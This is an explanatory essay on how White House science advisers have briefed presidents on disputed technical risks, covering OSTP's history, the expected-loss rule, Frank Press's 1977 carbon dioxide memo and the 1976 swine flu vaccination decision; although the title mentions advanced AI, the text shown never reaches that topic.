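# How White House science advisers have briefed presidents on uncertain technical risks, and what carries over to advanced AI

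## How technical advice reaches a president

The science adviser to the U.S. president briefs the president on science and technology. Dwight Eisenhower created the post in 1957, and since 1976 its holder has usually also directed the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), a small office that Congress placed inside the Executive Office of the President. Most of the job concerns research budgets and coordinating agencies. Occasionally the adviser has the harder task of telling a president about a danger that experts dispute and that will probably never materialize, but that would be very damaging if it did.

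An uncertain technical risk is a high-stakes danger that most qualified people judge improbable, though they give very different odds when looking at the same evidence. Swine influenza in 1976 and the year 2000 computer problem both reached the White House in roughly this form, and advanced AI is doing so now. What a president hears about such a risk depends a good deal on who delivers the warning and from which office.

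### From Vannevar Bush to the 1976 Act

In 1941 Franklin Roosevelt set up the Office of Scientific Research and Development to run wartime research. Its director, the engineer Vannevar Bush, reported directly to him, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP)* (2020). No statute established this arrangement, so later presidents could change or drop it. Harry Truman had a Science Advisory Committee in the Office of Defense Mobilization but met with it only occasionally. *The Rise and Fall of the Science Advisor to the President* (Pielke and Klein, 2009) reports that some members thought it a "good-for-nothing committee."

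In 1950 William Golden, an investment banker advising Truman's budget bureau, recorded the view of Lee DuBridge and James Killian, the heads of Caltech and MIT, that there was no value yet in planning a large organization to advise the White House on science. They expected that "when the crisis comes, the organization will spring up virtually automatically." The crisis came on October 4, 1957, when the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik. Eisenhower had said that year that he had not thought about putting a scientist in a White House policy post. Within five weeks of the launch he announced Killian's appointment and guaranteed him access to information throughout the government. Killian had trained in management, not science. Truman's committee moved to the White House with Killian as the President's Science Advisory Committee, and in 1962 John Kennedy gave the adviser a staff, the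 Office of Science and Technology.

The arrangement broke down under Richard Nixon. Scientists opposed his antiballistic missile system and a supersonic airliner, and his anger forced out DuBridge, by then his science adviser, according to Physics Today's *Past Science Advisers Counsel Bush Nominee* (2001). DuBridge's successor, Edward David, resigned in 1973, complaining that Nixon would not listen. That year the United States Code's *Reorganization Plan No. 1 of 1973* (1973) abolished the Office of Science and Technology and gave its functions to the director of the National Science Foundation, which funds basic research. Nixon ended the advisory committee, which the plan does not mention, by accepting its members' pro forma resignations and appointing no replacements.

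The historian Gregg Herken, in PBS News Hour's *Researchers Hope Obama Team Will Reinvigorate Role of Science Adviser* (2008), traced the office's abolition to the quarrels over missiles and airliners. Those quarrels surely soured Nixon on scientists, but DuBridge had left in 1970, three years before the office closed. Nixon gave Congress other reasons. He said the departments had built up their own research capability, his staff had grown too large, and he would rely mainly on the Defense Department for advice on military technology anyway.

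Part of this case survived him. When Gerald Ford asked whether to restore the post, Vice President Nelson Rockefeller answered on March 3, 1975 with a memo, the White House's *Re-establishing a Science and Technology Advisory Apparatus* (1975). Rockefeller agreed that the departments now had scientists of their own. He added that the old office had never fitted into the way the White House made policy, and that it had become a "special pleader" for its constituency. He still saw a need for the post, and among its functions he listed giving the president "early warning" of problems with a scientific component. The memo set out three designs:

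- a three-member council like the Council of Economic Advisers, at $2.5 to $5 million a year
- an office under a single director, at $1 to $1.5 million
- one adviser with up to three assistants, at $100,000 to $200,000

Arguments for and against followed each, and the last page had blank lines for Ford to mark his choice.

Ford took the middle course and sent Congress a bill that June. The final version reached his desk eleven months later with a one-page memo from his domestic policy aide, James Cannon. In the memo, *National Science and Technology Policy, Organization and Priorities Act of 1976*, Cannon (1976) recommended that Ford sign the bill and left a line for him to approve or disapprove. The budget office's tally of agency positions, placed behind the memo, showed eleven in favor, including the budget office itself, six with no objection, and one deferring to the others. Ford signed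 the bill on May 11, 1976.

Section 204 of the *National Science and Technology Policy, Organization, and Priorities Act of 1976* makes it the director's primary function to advise "on the scientific, engineering, and technological aspects of issues that require attention" at the top of government, in fields including the economy, national security, health, foreign relations and the environment. Section 205 adds a duty to study alternative ways of resolving "critical and emerging" problems and, as far as possible, to compare the alternatives' probable costs, benefits and impacts.

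The director has limited powers to carry out these duties. The director advises the National Security Council, which coordinates foreign and defense policy, only at the Council's request. Section 208 authorizes agencies to give the director information but does not require them to, which is much less than Eisenhower promised Killian. None of these sections entitles the director to a meeting with the president.

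### The rival channels

John Marburger, who advised George W. Bush, told Pielke and Klein that agencies make most decisions with technical content "at a level far below the White House." About 350 scientists advised the federal government in 1950. By 2003, some 8,000 sat on about 400 advisory committees, nearly all of them serving a department or agency. When a question reaches the president, the responsible department usually writes the first draft. The Department of Energy prepared the material on Yucca Mountain, the proposed nuclear waste repository in Nevada. Marburger's office reviewed it, conferred with the economic staff and others, and joined them in a meeting with Bush, who heard the options and made his decision there. If departments disagree, the dispute goes to a cabinet-level body such as the Domestic Policy Council, as the one over the ozone layer did in 1987.

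The Office of Management and Budget has more leverage than the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) because it assembles the president's spending plans. OSTP helps it set research priorities at the start of each cycle and later comments on agency requests. Those requests go to the budget office without passing through OSTP, and the Congressional Research Service notes that OSTP's director has no direct authority over either the agencies or the budget office. OSTP is also much smaller. In February 2020 it had 71 people, 34 of them on loan from other agencies, and an appropriation of about $5.5 million, while the budget office had 470 staff and $89.3 million in 2014. John Gibbons, Bill Clinton's first science adviser, said in Physics Today that the budget office dislikes being told what to do, so the adviser has to seem to be on its side.

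Technical advice also reaches the president through economists. The 1976 Act requires the OSTP director to work closely with the Council of Economic Advisers, and economic staff were present at the Yucca Mountain briefing before anything reached the president. In a dispute over a precaution, the estimates of its cost and of the danger can therefore come from different offices.

The security staff took over the military half of the science office's work in 1973, and the 1976 Act did not return it. Herken thinks the early advisers had almost the same standing as the national security adviser because their advice was about national security. Barack Obama later instructed the OSTP director to attend National Security Council meetings whenever science was on the agenda, but a president can withdraw such a directive.

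Scientists outside government can advise the president through the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), which George H. W. Bush created in 1990. The president appoints its members, and the science adviser normally chairs or co-chairs it. PCAST has few duties in law, so each president can fit its membership and topics to the administration's agenda, as Evans and Matthews point out in *Science Advice to the President*. A president can also leave it idle. It produced 36 reports under Obama but had produced none under Donald Trump by March 2020; Trump named his first members only in October 2019. The president can also appoint other advisers alongside OSTP without asking Congress, as Trump did for AI in his second term.

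Political aides see the president most. Neal Lane, Clinton's second science adviser, described an inner circle that had formed during the campaign and played cards together. Lane might see Clinton once a week or not for three weeks, and he kept in touch through a weekly two-page bulleted report. For David, reaching Nixon was "always an arm wrestle" with the people who kept the schedule.

A science adviser can have considerable influence with a president and still be overruled. Jimmy Carter's political staff wanted him to promise that the country would get 20% of its energy from renewable sources by 2000. They urged his science adviser, Frank Press, to support the goal because they feared Carter would reject it otherwise. Press judged the goal unachievable and declined, but Carter adopted it anyway. On this and other occasions, Carter told Press that he accepted the technical evaluation but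 would take another course for political reasons. Press thought this was reasonable for a president.

### Was the post ever influential?

Roger Pielke Jr., a political scientist, and his co-author Klein interviewed seven science advisers who had served presidents from Lyndon Johnson to George W. Bush. They concluded that the post had great influence only briefly and that the job has since become mostly coordinating research budgets. They doubt that the years after Sputnik were the golden age many scientists remember. Johnson's adviser, Donald Hornig, could not recall Johnson ever asking him to settle a scientific question. Even in the years after Sputnik, presidents overruled their scientists. *What it takes to be a presidential science adviser* (Physics Today, 2016) reports that Hornig remembered the advisory committee telling Kennedy not to attempt a Moon landing because of the cost.

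Two of their examples of political interference under Eisenhower happened before Killian took office, so they count against Eisenhower's reputation more than the post's. These are the 1954 loyalty hearings against the physicist Robert Oppenheimer and the firing of the head of the National Bureau of Standards, whose tests had embarrassed a maker of battery additives. But Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's adviser, wrote in 1963 that Killian and the committee had made possible many decisions the president could not otherwise have reached. Wiesner had held the job himself and had reason to praise it.

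The science adviser's standing declined as the departments hired their own experts, because the adviser was no longer the one person a president would naturally ask. In 2001, George W. Bush did not give his adviser the title of assistant to the president, which his two predecessors had given theirs.

### Confidential advice, public authority

An assistant to the president needs no Senate confirmation and can advise in confidence, while the director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy must be confirmed and is expected to testify before Congress. Some presidents have given one person both jobs. The executive branch has claimed that close advisers are immune from compelled testimony, but the only court to have ruled directly on the claim by 2020 rejected it. Allan Bromley, who held both titles under George H. W. Bush, suspected that colleagues kept him out of the inner circle because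 a Congress controlled by the other party could question him.

In *Mr. President, What About...?*, a report for The Scientist on a meeting of past and present advisers, Mervis wrote that advice "must remain confidential if it is to be useful," but that the adviser's authority comes from public acceptance of his expertise. An adviser who objects in public loses the president's ear, but one who stays silent may lose the trust of scientists, as Marburger did. He defended the Bush administration against charges that it misused science, and a Harvard professor said on public radio that Marburger had "become a prostitute." Lane's rule was to support the president's policies in public whether or not he agreed with them, but never to say anything false or misleading about the science.

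This rule protects the adviser's honesty, but it does not help the public judge whether the president heard a warning, because to outsiders an adviser who lost the argument looks much like one who never made it. The problem may have grown. Alondra Nelson, who advised Joe Biden, told a panel in March 2025 that public distrust of science had reached a peak, according to the Baker Institute's *Former presidential advisers discuss their role shaping science policy* (2025).

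### Laying out options or arguing for one

Pielke's 2007 book *The Honest Broker* supplies the usual terms for a second disagreement among advisers. An issue advocate uses expertise to narrow the president's choices toward one, while an honest broker uses it to widen the choices, or at least to clarify them and their consequences. Pielke objects to advocates who present a preferred policy as if the science alone required it, but not to open advocacy.

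Advisers have disagreed about whether their job includes supporting the president's policies. David thought that on missile defense an adviser should describe the problems and the options and never say "I'll support going ahead." Ronald Reagan's adviser George Keyworth told Physics Today that success meant being willing to "carry water for the president," and he spent much of his term promoting Reagan's missile defense program. Bromley held that an adviser who cannot support the president on a critical issue should resign.

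In practice one person does both. David himself argued hard for the last two Moon landings, Apollo 16 and 17, when Nixon's aides wanted to cancel them. The aides worried mainly that an accident on Apollo 17, which was scheduled for shortly before the 1972 election, would hurt Nixon's chances. David wrote to Nixon that the nation had already bought everything for the trips except the fuel, and he proposed flying Apollo 17 in December, after the vote. The delay reduced the political damage an accident could do to Nixon without changing the odds of one. Both missions flew.

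Pielke and Klein discuss a proposal to make the science adviser an honest broker, a kind of "options czar" who frames choices for the president. They think whether a president would want one depends on the president's habits. They could picture Obama using an adviser this way, but not George W. Bush, who relied on a small political circle. The role is also harder when experts dispute a risk, because even a list of options needs some statement of the odds, and the choice of which odds to include can favor one option over another.

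### The expected-loss rule and its limits

The standard way to compare the cost of a precaution with the danger it addresses is the expected-loss rule. Let p be the probability of the harm over some period, L the loss if it happens, and C the cost of a measure that would prevent it. The expected loss is p × L, and the rule is to act when

p × L > C

If the measure would only halve the chance of harm, the left side falls by half.

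In an invented example, engineers find a flaw in a valve that many large dams use. They estimate that a disastrous failure has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening in the next ten years and would cause $50 billion in damage. Replacing the valves would cost $20 million, which is less than the expected loss of $50 million, so the government should replace them.

Suppose the engineers disagree, with one group putting the risk at 1 in 100 and the other at 1 in 100,000. The first estimate gives an expected loss of $500 million, twenty-five times the cost of new valves, so under the rule the president should replace them. The second gives $500,000, a fortieth of the cost, so under the same rule the president should not. Both groups would favor replacement if it cost $100,000, and neither would if it cost $1 billion. At any price between $500,000 and $500 million, the two estimates lead to opposite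 decisions.

Averaging the two estimates doesn't settle whether to act, because the answer depends on the kind of average. The ordinary mean is about 1 in 200, which gives an expected loss of about $250 million, enough to justify acting under the rule. The geometric mean, which treats the estimates as differing by a ratio, is about 1 in 3,200, which gives an expected loss of about $16 million, too little to justify acting. People who pool forecasts use both means, and the rule doesn't specify which to use.

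The president can still apply the rule after deciding how much to trust each group. The valves are worth replacing if p exceeds C ÷ L, which is 1 in 2,500. If the president assigns probability w to the alarmed group being right and 1 − w to the other group being right, the combined estimate exceeds that threshold when w is above about 4%. So a president who thinks there is a 1 in 10 chance that the alarmed engineers are right should pay for the valves, and one who thinks the chance is 1 in 50 should not.

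This question is easier to answer than the original one, but engineering data will not settle it, because the two groups are arguing about those data. Answering it means judging people and methods, and a president has little to go on except what the adviser, the departments and the budget office report about them. If a briefing gives only one pooled figure, the people who prepared it have already made that judgment for the president.

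## Putting a wide range of outcomes on one page: the 1977 carbon dioxide memo

An adviser who does not want to choose the odds for a president can present the whole range of estimates. Frank Press did this for Jimmy Carter in a one-page memo about carbon dioxide on July 7, 1977. Burning coal, oil and natural gas releases carbon dioxide, which lets sunlight through but absorbs some of the heat that the earth radiates toward space, so adding it to the air warms the surface. By 1977 few specialists doubted that the gas was accumulating, but they disagreed about how much warming would follow and how soon.

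### Moynihan's attempt in 1969

Daniel Patrick Moynihan raised the subject of carbon dioxide eight years before the 1977 memo, while working for Richard Nixon. On September 17, 1969, he sent a one-page memo to John Ehrlichman, a senior Nixon aide, saying that carbon dioxide would rise 25% by 2000, which could raise the average temperature by 7°F and the sea by 10 feet. "Goodbye New York," he added. "Goodbye Washington, for that matter." PBS's *This government memo warned of climate change in 1969* includes the text.

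Moynihan's figures resemble those that Lyndon Johnson's science advisory committee published in 1965. According to Loetscher's *A History of Unsustainability* (2022), a study of climate advice that draws on OSTP's archives, the committee also expected 25% more carbon dioxide by 2000, but estimated the resulting warming at anywhere from 0.6 to 4°C. The top of that range is 7.2°F, so Moynihan seems to have passed on only the highest estimate. He did admit that the measurements were poor and that dust in the air might offset the warming. Carbon dioxide actually rose about 15% from 1965 to 2000.

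Moynihan wanted a worldwide monitoring system and thought NATO might run it. In 1971 Nixon's science advisers proposed one, with 16 stations and a peak cost of $23 million a year. Nobody built it, though the government added three measuring stations in 1973. *In 1971 The Nixon Administration Punted On A Revolutionary Climate Study* (CleanTechnica, 2024) reports that researchers at the National Security Archive, which collects declassified documents, could not find out why the system was not built.

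### Press's memo, part by part

Press wrote directly to the president, and his office, founded the year before, could do the follow-up work. He titled the memo *Release of Fossil CO2 and the Possibility of a Catastrophic Climate Change* (Press, 1977).

He began with the measurement that the air held 12% more carbon dioxide than before the industrial revolution. A federal physicist had used matching figures, 290 parts per million (ppm) in the 1800s and 325 ppm by 1975, in a 1975 letter that appears in an online exhibit by the American Institute of Physics. Measurements of air bubbles in old ice later lowered the preindustrial figure to about 280 ppm, so the true rise by 1977 was nearer 19%.

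Press then projected that carbon dioxide might reach 1.5 to 2 times the pre-industrial level within 60 years, by 2037. He wrote that this "will induce" a warming of 0.5 to 5°C, treating the warming as certain and only its size as unknown. A rise of 5°C in 60 years, he told Carter, would exceed the normal swing between an ice age and a warm period, which takes tens of thousands of years. He wrote that such a change could be catastrophic and might cause large crop failures at a time when a larger world population was already straining agriculture.

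He then explained the danger of waiting. The effects would become evident not long after 2000, and the world could not replace fossil fuels quickly at that point. The carbon dioxide already in the air would take about a thousand years to dissipate even after combustion had fallen sharply. A government that waited for visible proof would therefore begin a long change of energy sources with warming already under way, and completing the change would not reverse it. The simple expected-loss rule compares paying for a precaution now with never paying for it, so it leaves out the fact that a precaution against carbon dioxide protects less the longer the government waits.

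Carter had heard of the issue before, so Press told him what had changed. The "growing weight of scientific support," he wrote, had turned a speculation into a serious hypothesis, "worthy of a response that is neither complacent nor panicky." He also warned that the National Academy of Sciences, a private body that advises the government, would make a public statement within weeks. Scientists at a federal workshop in Miami Beach had reached a similar view in March 1977. According to a later Department of Energy report, they agreed that the question's potential impact was unprecedented and that existing research was too small to answer it in time.

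Press wrote that too little was known to justify "emergency action" to cut fossil fuel use in the near term. He recommended taking the hazard into account in long-term energy strategy, and using more nuclear power in addition to conservation. As insurance against relying too heavily on nuclear power, he wanted basic research on solar electricity, fuel from plants and other renewable sources. He was already working with the budget office on a national climate research program. The only thing he asked Carter to approve was more work with the agencies on research strategies.

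### A tenfold range without odds

The range is so wide partly because it combines two uncertainties, how much carbon dioxide people would emit and how strongly the climate would respond. A standard approximation separates them. If C₀ is the pre-industrial concentration, C the later one, and S the warming that each doubling eventually causes, then

warming = S × log₂(C ÷ C₀)

The warming is S at twice the old carbon dioxide level and about 0.58 × S at 1.5 times that level. The Academy's panel, led by the oceanographer Roger Revelle, published its findings later that month in the National Research Council's *Energy and Climate* (1977). The report's overview relied on the most complete climate model of the day, which gave 2 to 3°C of warming for a doubling. At Press's two concentrations, that means 1.2 to 3°C.

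Loetscher describes Press's range of 0.5 to 5°C as the Academy's finding, but the overview does not give that range. The panel did expect a rise of more than 6°C, but for the period between 2150 and 2200, when carbon dioxide might be four to eight times its old level. Press did not explain where his figures came from.

Press also gave no best estimate and no odds for any part of the range, so Carter could not have applied the expected-loss rule. The ends of the range described very different problems. The panel thought that waste heat from energy use might add up to 0.5°C, and expected the effects to be mainly local. Press based the title and the ice-age comparison on a rise of 5°C, and offered no comparison for 0.5°C. The ice-age comparison was a little strong, since the panel put temperatures in the middle latitudes during the last ice age at 5 to 10°C below the present. A rise of 5°C would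 match the low end of that difference, not exceed it.

Carter could reasonably have accepted all the recommendations even if he expected only mild warming, because research was cheap and nuclear and solar power would also have reduced the country's dependence on imported oil. Similarly, both groups of engineers in the earlier example would have paid $100,000 for the valves. This is good drafting for a president who must decide before the experts agree. The title gave Carter a reason to read the page, and the request was small enough that he had little reason to refuse it. But the memo did not indicate what he should do if later evidence pointed to the upper end of the range.

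Press also avoided the hardest conflict by not mentioning coal. Carter's administration was promoting coal to replace imported oil, and coal releases more carbon dioxide than oil or gas for the same energy. When the Academy's report came out, the New York Times put it on the front page under a headline about heavy use of coal.

### What Carter decided

The surviving copy of the memo bears a stamp showing that the president had seen it. Jay Hakes, a former director of Carter's presidential library, says in the Columbia Energy Exchange podcast *The Untold History of Climate Science and Politics* that Carter also initialed the memo and approved the idea of spending more on solar energy. Hakes also recalls Press predicting that solar panels would probably become cheaper than coal, but the memo contains no such forecast.

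The memo reached Carter with a note from James Schlesinger, who called the policy implications "still too uncertain to warrant Presidential involvement and policy initiatives," according to The Guardian's *The 1977 White House Climate Memo That Should Have Changed the World* (2022). The Guardian describes Schlesinger as the energy secretary, but in July he was still Carter's energy adviser because Congress had not finished creating the Department of Energy. He and Frank Press, the science adviser who wrote the memo, agreed that nobody should restrict fossil fuels yet. They disagreed over whether the danger should influence energy plans, and Schlesinger was in charge of those plans.

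The research went ahead, and in September 1978 Carter signed the National Climate Program Act. Press and the act's sponsors in Congress had wanted different things from it. George Brown, a California congressman, hoped it would give farmers, local industries and state officials forecasts they could use. Press told a Senate hearing in June 1977 that climate predictions were too "probabilistic" for that and argued for research to guide national policy. The new Department of Energy also ran a program on the effects of carbon dioxide from 1978 until 1981, when the Reagan administration cut off most of its money.

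Energy policy moved the other way. After the Iranian revolution drove up oil prices in 1979, Carter backed synthetic fuels made from coal and oil shale, which emit more carbon dioxide than ordinary oil. In June 1980 he signed a law creating a federal corporation to develop them. The country also didn't follow Press's advice on nuclear power, and utilities ordered no new reactors for about thirty years after 1978. Stuart Eizenstat, Carter's domestic policy adviser, told The Guardian that Carter encouraged both conservation and domestic oil and gas because dependence on foreign oil was dangerous and alternative energy was in its infancy.

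### The Charney report

In 1979 Press asked the Academy to check the carbon dioxide forecasts. The meteorologist Jule Charney led the panel. Most of its members had done little work on the subject before, and Barbat (1979), in *CO2 Newsletter, Vol. 1, no. 2*, wrote that this was deliberate because Press wanted an impartial examination. The panel compared the existing climate models, looked for reasons why they might all be wrong, and found none that would make the warming negligible.

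The 1979 Charney report estimated that doubling carbon dioxide would most probably warm the earth by about 3°C, with a probable error of 1.5°C either way. This was more useful than Press's range because it separated the climate's response from guesses about future emissions and gave the value the experts thought most likely. The panel also warned that the oceans would absorb heat and delay the warming by decades, so a large change might be inevitable before anyone noticed it. Verner Suomi, who chaired the Academy board responsible for the study, wrote in the foreword that a wait-and-see policy "may mean waiting until it is too late."

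The panel did not estimate when the warming would arrive, and Press's office asked for a follow-up study before the report was public. A new panel under the economist Thomas Schelling answered in April 1980 with an eleven-page letter. It concluded that change would come gradually, leaving ample time to adapt, and recommended more research. Loetscher argues that the office picked members who would play down the danger, citing an internal memo that calls them "our proposed group." The phrase shows that Press's staff helped choose the panel but not why they chose these people, and Revelle was also a member.

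### How the projections have held up

The concentration forecast was good. All Our Yesterdays' *July 7, 1979* (2026), a blog post that misdates the memo by two years, puts the present level at 430 ppm. That is 1.54 times the modern pre-industrial figure of 280 ppm and 1.48 times the 290 ppm in the 1975 letter. At the recent pace of 2 to 3 ppm a year, the concentration will be about 1.6 times the pre-industrial level in 2037, toward the lower end of his range.

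The warming is harder to score because Press did not name a starting point. Bradley (2025), in *Catastrophic Climate Change*, counts about 0.8°C since 1977, while the main surface temperature records show nearer 1°C. Counting from the late nineteenth century, which fits Press's pre-industrial baseline better, gives about 1.4°C. All three figures fall within the range but far below its top, partly because of the ocean delay that the Charney panel described. With S at 3°C, the formula gives about 1.9°C of eventual warming from today's carbon dioxide alone. Even so, reaching 5°C by 2037 would take more than 3°C of further warming in eleven years, and no mainstream projection comes close to that.

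Press was right that effects would be evident soon after 2000. The large-scale crop failures he feared have not happened, although warming has slowed the growth of farm output in many regions.

Bradley, who writes for a free-market energy blog, thinks that the record discredits the upper bound and that Carter was right not to act on it. He finds that the warming is about a third of the range's midpoint, 2.75°C. But Press never offered the midpoint as a forecast, and Bradley's comparison assumes that all the warming should have arrived by 2037. Bradley's objection to the title is stronger. Press used the word "catastrophic" there because of an outcome whose probability he did not give, and that outcome will not occur on his schedule.

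The Guardian's article is right about the danger and the harm from delay. In January 1981 Carter's Council on Environmental Quality recommended keeping carbon dioxide at or below 420 ppm, and the concentration passed that level in 2021. The article also treats the memo as a sound warning that Carter failed to heed. He did much of what Press had asked for, which was mainly research, though he did not let the hazard shape his long-term energy strategy, where Schlesinger's advice and the price of oil counted for more.

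Loetscher blames Press for understanding the science and choosing not to push for action. But some leading climate scientists were just as cautious. Wallace Broecker of Columbia University told a senator in 1980 that carbon dioxide "should not become an immediate ingredient in energy policy decisions," because the predictions were too uncertain to justify limits on coal. Revelle and three colleagues disagreed, and had urged the White House in July 1979 to take immediate steps. Press's later conduct is harder to defend than his memo. In November 1979, as the Charney report came out, he sent Carter a list of ways to increase oil and gas supplies, including drilling farther offshore and persuading other industrial countries to invest in synthetic fuels.

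## Asking experts for the odds: the 1976 swine flu decision

Frank Press gave Jimmy Carter a range of outcomes without odds. Sixteen months earlier, in March 1976, Gerald Ford had asked for the odds of a pandemic after a new flu virus appeared at an Army camp. His health officials answered that the odds were unknown. Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country, but the pandemic never came. He halted the program that December because some people had become paralyzed after their shots.

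In 1977 Joseph Califano, Carter's health secretary, asked two Harvard professors to reconstruct the decision: Richard Neustadt, who studied the presidency, and Harvey Fineberg, a physician. For *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), they drew on official files and interviews, and looked for at least three accounts of each meeting. Most participants spoke to them after the program had failed, so some may have remembered their doubts as stronger than they were.

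### The outbreak at Fort Dix

Recruits at Fort Dix, New Jersey, began falling ill in January 1976. One refused to go to the hospital, joined an overnight hike and died. On February 12 the federal Center for Disease Control (CDC) in Atlanta found swine flu in samples from him and three other men. Further tests brought the count to thirteen cases. Antibodies in blood samples suggested that up to 500 recruits had caught the virus, nearly all without becoming seriously ill. *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006), by two of the CDC officials in charge, gives the number as more than 200. Investigators searched the rest of New Jersey, other Army camps and foreign countries, and found no person-to-person spread elsewhere.

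The outbreak was small, but specialists had reasons to worry. The virus had different surface proteins from the flu then in circulation, and people under 50 had probably never been exposed to it. Leading experts assumed that a pandemic always followed such a change, as it had in 1957 and 1968. Edwin Kilbourne, a prominent flu researcher, had just argued in the New York Times that pandemics came every eleven years. The virus was also related to the one that specialists blamed for the 1918 pandemic, which killed about 500,000 Americans, many of them young adults. But no laboratory test could measure how deadly the new strain was, and Neustadt and Fineberg found that nobody at CDC knew of any reason to think it was as dangerous as the 1918 virus.

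### Sencer's memo

CDC's director, David Sencer, convened the agency's Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices on March 10. The members were outside experts, but Sencer nominated them, chaired their meetings and supplied their staff. The committee was short of time because manufacturers grew flu vaccine in chicken eggs and had just used up their supply on the next season's regular vaccine. To have swine flu vaccine by autumn, manufacturers would need to order more eggs within about two weeks.

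The committee agreed that a pandemic was possible, that manufacturers should make vaccine, and that CDC should plan how to give it. Most members privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20%, and Kilbourne, who attended, thought one very likely. None of them argued for a figure at the meeting, because they regarded such estimates as personal judgment rather than science. Russell Alexander, a public health professor at the University of Washington, asked at what point they would stop preparing to immunize everyone and store the vaccine instead. A New York Times reporter who was present told Neustadt and Fineberg that nobody answered Alexander. Sencer and his staff had dismissed storage the day before because a shot takes two weeks to give protection, and they thought air travelers would spread the virus before clinics could catch up.

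On March 13 Sencer finished a nine-page memo to David Mathews, the secretary of health, education, and welfare, which he wrote knowing that it would go on to the president. He listed the link to the 1918 virus among his facts. Among his assumptions he put a "strong possibility" of widespread swine flu the next winter, and he called the situation "go or no go." He offered four courses:

- no action
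- a minimum response, in which the government would buy vaccine for the 58 million people in its own programs and leave the rest to private demand, for up to $40 million
- a program run entirely by government, for $190 million
- a combined program using state agencies and private doctors, for about $134 million, to immunize 213 million people in three months

Sencer recommended the combined program. Neustadt and Fineberg think he wrote up three of his four options so that readers would reject them. He also left out an option Alexander had raised, making enough vaccine for everyone and holding it until swine flu reappeared. By contrast, Nelson Rockefeller's memo on the science office a year earlier had given Ford three designs he could reasonably have chosen.

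### From "possible" to "will"

Sencer took the memo to Mathews on March 15. Mathews asked for the probability of a pandemic, and James Dickson, a senior health official, answered, "Unknown." Mathews took this to mean the probability was above zero. He later told Neustadt and Fineberg that this was enough to act on, because no politician could tell voters after a pandemic that the government had not tried because the odds were only 2% or 5%.

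That same morning he wrote to James Lynn, Ford's budget director, that there was evidence of a coming epidemic and that the 1918 virus would return. He wrote that, according to projections, it "will kill one million Americans in 1976." Nobody at the March 10 meeting had predicted this. The members' private odds were for the virus spreading, and most expected the disease to be fairly mild. Neustadt and Fineberg suggest that some members would have put similar, separate odds on the disease being severe. Multiplying the two would put the chance of another 1918 between 1 in 2,500 (2% of 2%) and 1 in 25 (20% of 20%).

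Lynn's staff suspected that CDC was exaggerating to get money, but they had few contacts among the scientists, so they questioned the cost estimates instead of the science. James Cavanaugh, an aide on the White House's Domestic Council, asked the health department whether the government could order vaccine at once and decide later how to use it. An official there said no, because air travel could spread the flu quickly. Lynn's deputy, Paul O'Neill, saw no point in making the president decide twice. Refusing also looked dangerous because someone might leak the memo, which one adviser called "a gun to our head."

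Ford discussed the proposal with his aides on March 22. In *Swine Influenza Program Meeting*, part of the briefing packet, Lynn (1976) suggested that Ford ask Mathews for the probability of an epidemic. According to an attached sheet of uncertainties, the virus had spread between people only at Fort Dix, and antibiotics, which doctors lacked in 1918, might make that year a poor guide. The sheet also included a question about the virologists' argument against mass immunization. Theodore Cooper, the assistant secretary for health, answered for the department and declined to give a probability, though he once offered "one to 99," which could mean a 1% chance or anything from 1% to 99%.

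Aides warned Ford that he could not win politically whether or not the flu came. Nobody warned him about serious side effects, children's doses or liability insurance, all of which later caused trouble. He favored going ahead but wanted to hear from scientists outside the government first.

Ford had no science adviser in the White House to question the case for mass vaccination. OSTP did not exist until that May. Guyford Stever, the director of the National Science Foundation, held the adviser's title under Nixon's 1973 reorganization but worked outside the White House, and Neustadt and Fineberg describe the post as "in abeyance."

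### The meeting of March 24

Cavanaugh drew up the list of scientists with Cooper, who consulted Sencer. They invited Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin, bitter rivals who had developed the two polio vaccines. Sabin had already indicated support, so Cavanaugh reasoned that Salk would point out any weakness in the program. Cavanaugh did not know Alexander, and nobody proposed inviting him.

Salk spoke first and strongly urged mass immunization, and Sabin followed. Ford went around the table, then asked for a show of hands on whether to proceed. Every hand went up. He asked for objections, and a long silence followed. He then offered to see anyone with doubts alone in the Oval Office and waited there for a few minutes, but nobody came. One expert later regretted not telling him to hold off immunization "until we are sure this is a real threat."

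Ford then walked to the press room with Salk and Sabin and announced the program. He said no one knew how serious the threat was, but that "we cannot afford to take a chance with the health of our nation." He asked Congress for $135 million to make vaccine for every person in the country, and Congress approved it.

Ford had asked for dissent more directly than most presidents do, but many of those present thought he had already decided and had invited them only for show. Sencer had telephoned one of them the night before to tell him when to speak. Ford also should have asked for the odds of a pandemic rather than a vote on whether to proceed. A scientist who put the odds at 2% and one who put them at 20% could both vote to proceed, so the show of hands hid their disagreement. That evening CBS reported that some public health officials thought the program premature but were afraid to say so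 publicly. According to Neustadt and Fineberg, the network's sources included experts inside CDC.

### Shots, paralysis and the halt

The schedule began to slip the next day. Maurice Hilleman, who ran the virus laboratories at the drug company Merck, told officials that they "couldn't possibly have 200 million doses by fall." The plan assumed one dose per person, but trials in June found that a single dose either failed to protect children or gave many of them sore arms and fevers. Insurers then declined to cover the manufacturers against lawsuits, and the manufacturers would not bottle the vaccine without insurance.

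Congress settled the insurance problem in August by having the government assume the liability, but only after a frightening outbreak that officials at first suspected was swine flu. The illness, later named Legionnaires' disease, killed 34 people connected with a Philadelphia hotel, as Christopher Klein recounts for History.com.

Vaccination began on October 1. Ten days later three people over 70, all with heart conditions, died shortly after getting shots at the same Pittsburgh clinic, and nine states suspended their programs. Donald Millar, who ran the program at CDC, then pointed out that 10 to 12 of every 100,000 people in their early seventies die each day. Laboratory tests cleared the vaccine, and Ford got his own shot on television. Neustadt and Fineberg argue that officials could easily have foreseen such a coincidence and should have prepared the states and the press for it.

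In November a Minnesota doctor reported that a patient had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a usually temporary but sometimes fatal paralysis, after a flu shot. More cases followed, and a CDC survey of neurologists in eleven states suggested a higher risk among vaccinated people. Officials could not list this risk on the consent form until they had measured it. On December 16 Cooper and Mathews recommended stopping the vaccinations, and Ford agreed that day.

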